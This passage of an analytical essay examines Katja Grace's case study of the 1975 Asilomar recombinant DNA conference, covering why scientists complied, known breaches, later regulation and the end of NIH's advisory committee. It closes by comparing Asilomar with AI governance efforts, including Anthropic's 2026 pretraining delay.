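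MIRI says the conference "plausibly averted regulation". In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that the country had avoided restrictive legislation and that scientists had benefited from their forthrightness. But in a later interview, Berg said that Congress had been heading toward a ban and changed its mind because of money, once Boyer's company Genentech had shown that the technology could be a business. If the later account is right, the conference mostly helped by delaying legislation long enough for that to happen.

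MIRI leaves open whether avoiding legislation was good for anyone besides the scientists. In hindsight, flexible guidelines suited a danger that kept shrinking, and Baltimore thinks they could be relaxed gradually because they weren't law. If the danger had grown, their weak enforcement would have been a problem. As Barkstrom points out, the NIH's only sanction was to withdraw its funding.

Grace also lists a possible downside. Baltimore thought that worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural pathogens, even though these were still the more promising weapons. This is one man's impression, and Grace couldn't tell how large the effect was.

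### Deliberate misuse

The good safety record covers accidents. Grace writes that recombinant DNA doesn't appear to have made biological warfare much more dangerous, but in an endnote she quotes the Federation of American Scientists as saying that Soviet weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA methods to engineer biological weapons. This emerged after the fall of the Soviet Union. The reported research included hybrid viruses and microbes that spread more easily, caused worse disease, or resisted existing antibiotics and vaccines.

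Making bacteria resistant to antibiotics was the first type of experiment Berg's committee had asked scientists to put off. The committee had identified something dangerous here, but the people who pursued it did so on purpose. The endnote describes research but no attack or outbreak, so it doesn't contradict Baltimore's view that natural organisms make better weapons.

The conference deliberately left out military uses of recombinant DNA, even though its own working group on plasmids thought they were perhaps the greatest hazard. Berg explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. They were probably right. The Soviet Union had already signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and a laboratory that ignored a treaty was unlikely to obey the NIH. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the treaty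 covered recombinant DNA. The exclusion may have made little difference in practice, but it means the conference can't be credited with handling the risks of recombinant DNA as a whole.

### Later regulation and the end of the RAC

Grace writes that there were "never any other federal regulations brought in to control the issue". Her evidence is an interview in which Berg says Congress passed no law. His claim is narrower than hers, because agencies can regulate a new technology under existing laws.

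In 1986, the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of biotechnology products among the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. Unlike the NIH, these agencies could regulate private companies. Grace's statement is roughly right about ordinary laboratory research but wrong about recombinant DNA in general.

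The framework also had to cover organisms meant for release, such as engineered crops. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* criticizes the thinking that came out of Asilomar for equating containment with safety, which does not work when the purpose is to release an organism into the open environment.

The RAC continued after most of the worries that led to its creation had faded. By 2015 it dealt mainly with gene therapy, according to Berg. In 2019 the NIH replaced it with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which had a broader remit covering new biotechnologies. A news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that members learned by email in May 2025 that the NIH was closing the committee. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams 2026), a critical report for the advocacy group Public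 Citizen, dates the termination to June and says that a federal database lists cost-cutting as the reason.

The exact end date is unclear. The committee last met on 29 September 2025, and NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page shows a new charter filed five days earlier. The charter puts the annual cost at about $421,000, including staff.

The guidelines outlasted the committee, but the NIH now plans to replace them too. In August it issued a *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October, on a draft policy that would cover biohazards in general. According to a table of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026), the new rules would still apply only as a condition of funding. They would cover natural pathogens that cause human disease, which the current guidelines do not, and would let a single member of an institution's biosafety committee approve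 some low-risk work with modified organisms.

The draft fits what biologists have learned since 1975. The Asilomar rules applied to experiments because they used recombinant DNA, but the use of that method turned out to predict danger poorly. The draft policy would cover an unmodified virus that makes people ill but not a genetically modified plant.

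## What the report learned from how the scientists acted

In 1974 biologists gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, although nobody could have forced them to. In the last part of the case study, Grace asks how this happened and what it can teach people trying to reduce other risks. She calls her answers subjective judgments based on scattered information, and says she can't guarantee their accuracy.

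### Why the scientists complied

Grace gives most of the credit to informal social mechanisms, such as persuasion and pressure among colleagues. Pollack had no official responsibility for safety when he telephoned Berg. Two of the working-group chairmen, Aaron Shatkin and Donald Brown, gathered information about the hazards by writing to people they knew. Grace thinks informal pressure was also a large part of why people followed the NIH Guidelines.

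Grace's praise for informal pressure fits the moratorium much better than the guidelines. Baltimore told her that the NIH then provided upward of 90% of research money, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its rules. A biologist who ignored the guidelines could therefore lose almost any chance of a grant. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* lists both professional obligation and fear of losing NIH money as motives for complying. Elsewhere in the case study, Grace writes that the funding arrangement forced almost all biological researchers to comply, which is hard to reconcile with giving informal pressure so much credit.

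Even the moratorium had some official support. On the day Berg announced it, the director of the NIH promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations, and scientists with NIH grants could have inferred that ignoring the moratorium might put their funding at risk. The committee also kept its request small, which makes full compliance less surprising. Baltimore explained that they asked for a halt only to experiments whose dangers were obvious enough for people to accept the request without much thought.

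Companies are a better example of informal pressure to follow the guidelines, because the NIH had no power over them. Berg said they conformed more than almost any academic center. He thought this was because their laboratories were in the middle of towns, where neighbors would have picketed any company they caught ignoring the rules. This social pressure came from the public, and it worked because building secure facilities was cheaper for the companies than being closed down.

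Two stories in Grace's endnotes show colleagues discouraging caution. Andrew Lewis had a potentially dangerous hybrid of SV40 and a human respiratory virus, and hesitated to share it with other laboratories. Watson accused him of conspiring to keep it at the NIH and threatened to complain to the NIH director, to *Science* and to Congress. Later, in 1973, Cohen and Boyer drafted a paper with a sentence saying that scientists should carefully consider the possible biohazards of such work. A reviewer called the sentence "ridiculous", and they took it out.

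### The known breaches

The best-known violation of the guidelines happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene for insulin in early 1977. To carry the gene into bacteria, he used a plasmid that the RAC had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, describes the breach as inadvertent. Ullrich and his colleagues learned of it on 1 March. The head of the laboratory, William Rutter, discussed it with the deputy director of the NIH, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and a colleague announced the success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the breach.

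Only five weeks had passed since the second plasmid was certified. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so quickly, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. The breach probably didn't increase the danger, since Cook-Deegan describes the certified plasmid as *less* safe than the one Ullrich had used too early. But the public didn't hear about the breach for months, even though a senior NIH official knew. Violations of the moratorium could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

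The NIH did sometimes punish researchers by withholding money. In the summer of 1980, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used recombinant genes in experiments on people in Israel and Italy without the university's permission. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) records that, after the experiments were over, an NIH institute withheld $162,283 of his funding because he had broken both the guidelines and the rules on human subjects.

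### Concreteness and forethought

Grace concludes that academics can take improbable and unobserved risks fairly seriously, at least when the risks are also specific and imminent. The dangers discussed at Asilomar were improbable and hard to estimate, and the scientists themselves called them speculative. But the dangers involved particular genes in a particular bacterium, and experiments that someone could do the following month.

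Some of the dangers were also familiar. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and that a 1961–62 survey found antibodies to the virus in many people who had received the vaccine. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, adds that Berg discussed his plans in an NIH building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their work.

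The Berg committee took specific dangers more seriously than vague ones. It asked for a halt to work with tumor viruses but only for care with ordinary animal DNA. Richard Roblin, a committee member, recalled an argument that concern should reflect what scientists knew, and they had some idea how a tumor virus might behave in a bacterium. But seven months later the conference put animal-virus DNA and DNA from warm-blooded animals in the same risk class, so vagueness seems to have delayed strict precautions without preventing them.

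Grace found no sign that anyone had studied the risks of recombinant DNA years in advance. The new method took Baltimore completely by surprise, and he thought he would probably have heard if anyone had predicted it. The scientists therefore mounted a large response to the risk without a small, early research effort to build on.

People had already thought about related problems. The first Asilomar conference, in January 1973, was about the hazards of tumor viruses. It took place just over two years before the second, though Berg remembered the gap as about a year and a half. In 1970 Singer and her husband had invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, a bioethicist. Kass afterwards sent them a letter recommending that scientists raise ethical problems by writing to a journal. Singer did so in 1973, but Grace couldn't tell whether Kass had influenced her. Berg had thought many of the fears were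 red herrings.

Early work on the exact problem wasn't necessary for a response, but it might still have been useful. Someone with a few years to work on it might have noticed that the disabled bacteria could live on what their wild relatives released.

### Four weaknesses in the decisions

Grace looked for features of the process that might have led to bad decisions if the danger had been real. She did not try to list the process's strengths, so her account is deliberately one-sided.

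Scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe. Pollack, who had started the controversy, admitted that it was easy for him to worry because he didn't need the technique. He thought that if he had been using it, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. A more innocent explanation is that people know more about their own work and the work really was safe. Grace points out that if so, a discussion among experts should have settled the matter quickly.

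Small groups also controlled the decisions. The organizers expected to lose a vote on the final statement, so they planned not to hold one. But Brenner, who was also an organizer, asked for a vote, and the organizers won overwhelmingly. Boyer called the meeting a "nightmare" and Cohen compared it to a witch hunt, though they had invented the technique and were not neutral. Still, a show of hands is a poor test of whether people feel intimidated. The organizers' fear of losing suggests that they did not think they controlled the room, but some participants may have felt controlled.

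Some scientists believed that nobody should ever restrict research. Roblin recalled that a few people opposed the moratorium on this ground alone. Grace found this belief troubling because following it would be disastrous once a truly destructive experiment became possible. Those who held it were a minority at Asilomar and lost. A milder belief, that scientists should regulate themselves, was much more common, and Fredrickson treats it as the central theme of the controversy.

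The participants had motives besides public safety, especially avoiding outside regulation. The working group on plasmids was angry that the organizers had ignored much of its work, and its chairman wanted its report published in full. The organizers refused because it might look like a minority report. Baltimore had already warned that others would take over the issue if the scientists couldn't agree. The desire to avoid regulation could have reduced safety by leading scientists to hide disagreement, or improved it by giving them a reason to accept restrictions.

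### What shaped the outcome

Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers thought important. Nobody can work out from one conference how much each factor mattered. The evidence for them also varies a lot. For example, novels and films about deadly germs probably frightened the public, but it is hard to say how they affected the conference.

Apart from the funders, the lawyers have the best claim to having influenced the scientists. Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, had asked Berg for a chance to speak, and on the last evening he explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. He also said that Department of Labor inspectors might visit unannounced. Dworkin later wrote that any lawyer would have found his talk elementary, but that it shocked and frightened the scientists. Berg remembered some of them turning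 pale, and called that evening the turning point of the meeting. The next day they approved the recommendations. Another participant, Robert Sinsheimer, agreed that the talk had worked but was disturbed that his colleagues seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving someone cancer.

The threat of legislation also pushed the scientists to act. Brenner repeatedly warned that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government would step in. The conference did not end this threat, so Grace gives the scientists' openness too much credit when she writes that it defused the fears that might have led outsiders to take control. In March 1977, two years after the conference, protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences. By Cook-Deegan's account, two bills to regulate the research were already before Congress, fourteen more followed over the next few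 years, and people considered legislation inevitable.

The argument for having reporters there rests mainly on Berg's opinion that their presence kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else would have to live with. The reporters could ask questions and join the evening discussions, as long as they published nothing until the conference was over. Their presence didn't guarantee calm coverage. The day after the conference, a front-page headline in the *Boston Globe* mentioned the danger of an "Andromeda Strain", the killer microbe in Michael Crichton's novel.

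Berg and Baltimore also credited the narrow agenda. They had limited the conference to scientific questions, on which the participants could claim some expertise. Berg contrasted this with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people talked past each other about when life begins. Krimsky thought this choice severely limited Asilomar as a way of making policy. Because the conference left out misuse, human genetics and commerce, he thought it could supply only one of the inputs a policy needed.

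Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. Berg and Baltimore wanted an agreement that would let research resume, and a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. Krimsky was asking whether the agreement covered the problem, and the Soviet weapons program later showed that it didn't. Berg answered that people would deal with the other issues as they became imminent, but that works only if someone does deal with them.

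The size of the field and the role of commerce matter most for anyone who wants to repeat Asilomar. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus had become far harder to reach, because there were many more scientists and commercial pressure had made competition more intense. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Yet his account of the companies that followed the guidelines suggests that commerce can encourage compliance once rules exist, though it may be a bigger obstacle to agreeing on them.

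### Asilomar as a model for AI

Grace does not apply these factors to AI one by one, and the best-known attempts to borrow from Asilomar came after her case study. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar itself. Rees took part, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2017), which he had helped to found. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 general commitments on research, ethics and long-term risks.

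Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* suggests defining an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. The 2017 conference was held at the same location as the original and also used expert principles, but it wasn't an Asilomar by this definition because nobody stopped any research.

In March 2023, an open letter from FLI called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. No leading laboratory stopped. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, most of the signatories were not giving up work of their own, and no agency like the NIH backed them.

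Some scholars have criticized FLI for copying the faults of the 1975 conference along with its form, since it too held an invitation-only meeting and relied on experts to write the rules, which is close to the old complaint about small groups. Krimsky's complaint about the agenda applies less well, because the AI principles cover military uses and the sharing of benefits. They could cover so much partly because they were general and didn't commit anyone to a particular sacrifice.

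### Voluntary restraint in 2026

AI companies have begun to describe the problem much as Rees did. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

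In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, slowed down on its own to a limited extent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Like the scientists who observed the moratorium, Anthropic held back because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

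The two cases differ most in who stopped. The moratorium applied to every laboratory, so a biologist who obeyed it lost little ground to rivals, whereas Anthropic's competitors could carry on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

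The six-week delay does much less to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A company that slows down alone may therefore give up much of its lead for very little extra time. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gains by using the delay for its stated purpose of improving security and alignment.

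Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

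Anthropic did not obviously suffer commercially for any of this. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). That is only one morning's trading, and investors may have had other reasons to buy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also relies on informal pressure. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for staff, but the evidence is his own account of his own company. Amodei also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Pollack's remark about his own work is a reason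 to be wary of that promise, because the people deciding whether to stop would be the ones with the most to lose. Outside evaluators could help, and Anthropic has begun to give some of them roughly the access its employees have.

The biggest contrast with 1975 is the purpose of the restraint. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were "all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Amodei wants legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start. A law could do for AI companies what NIH money did for biologists, though only within one country. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he argues that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.
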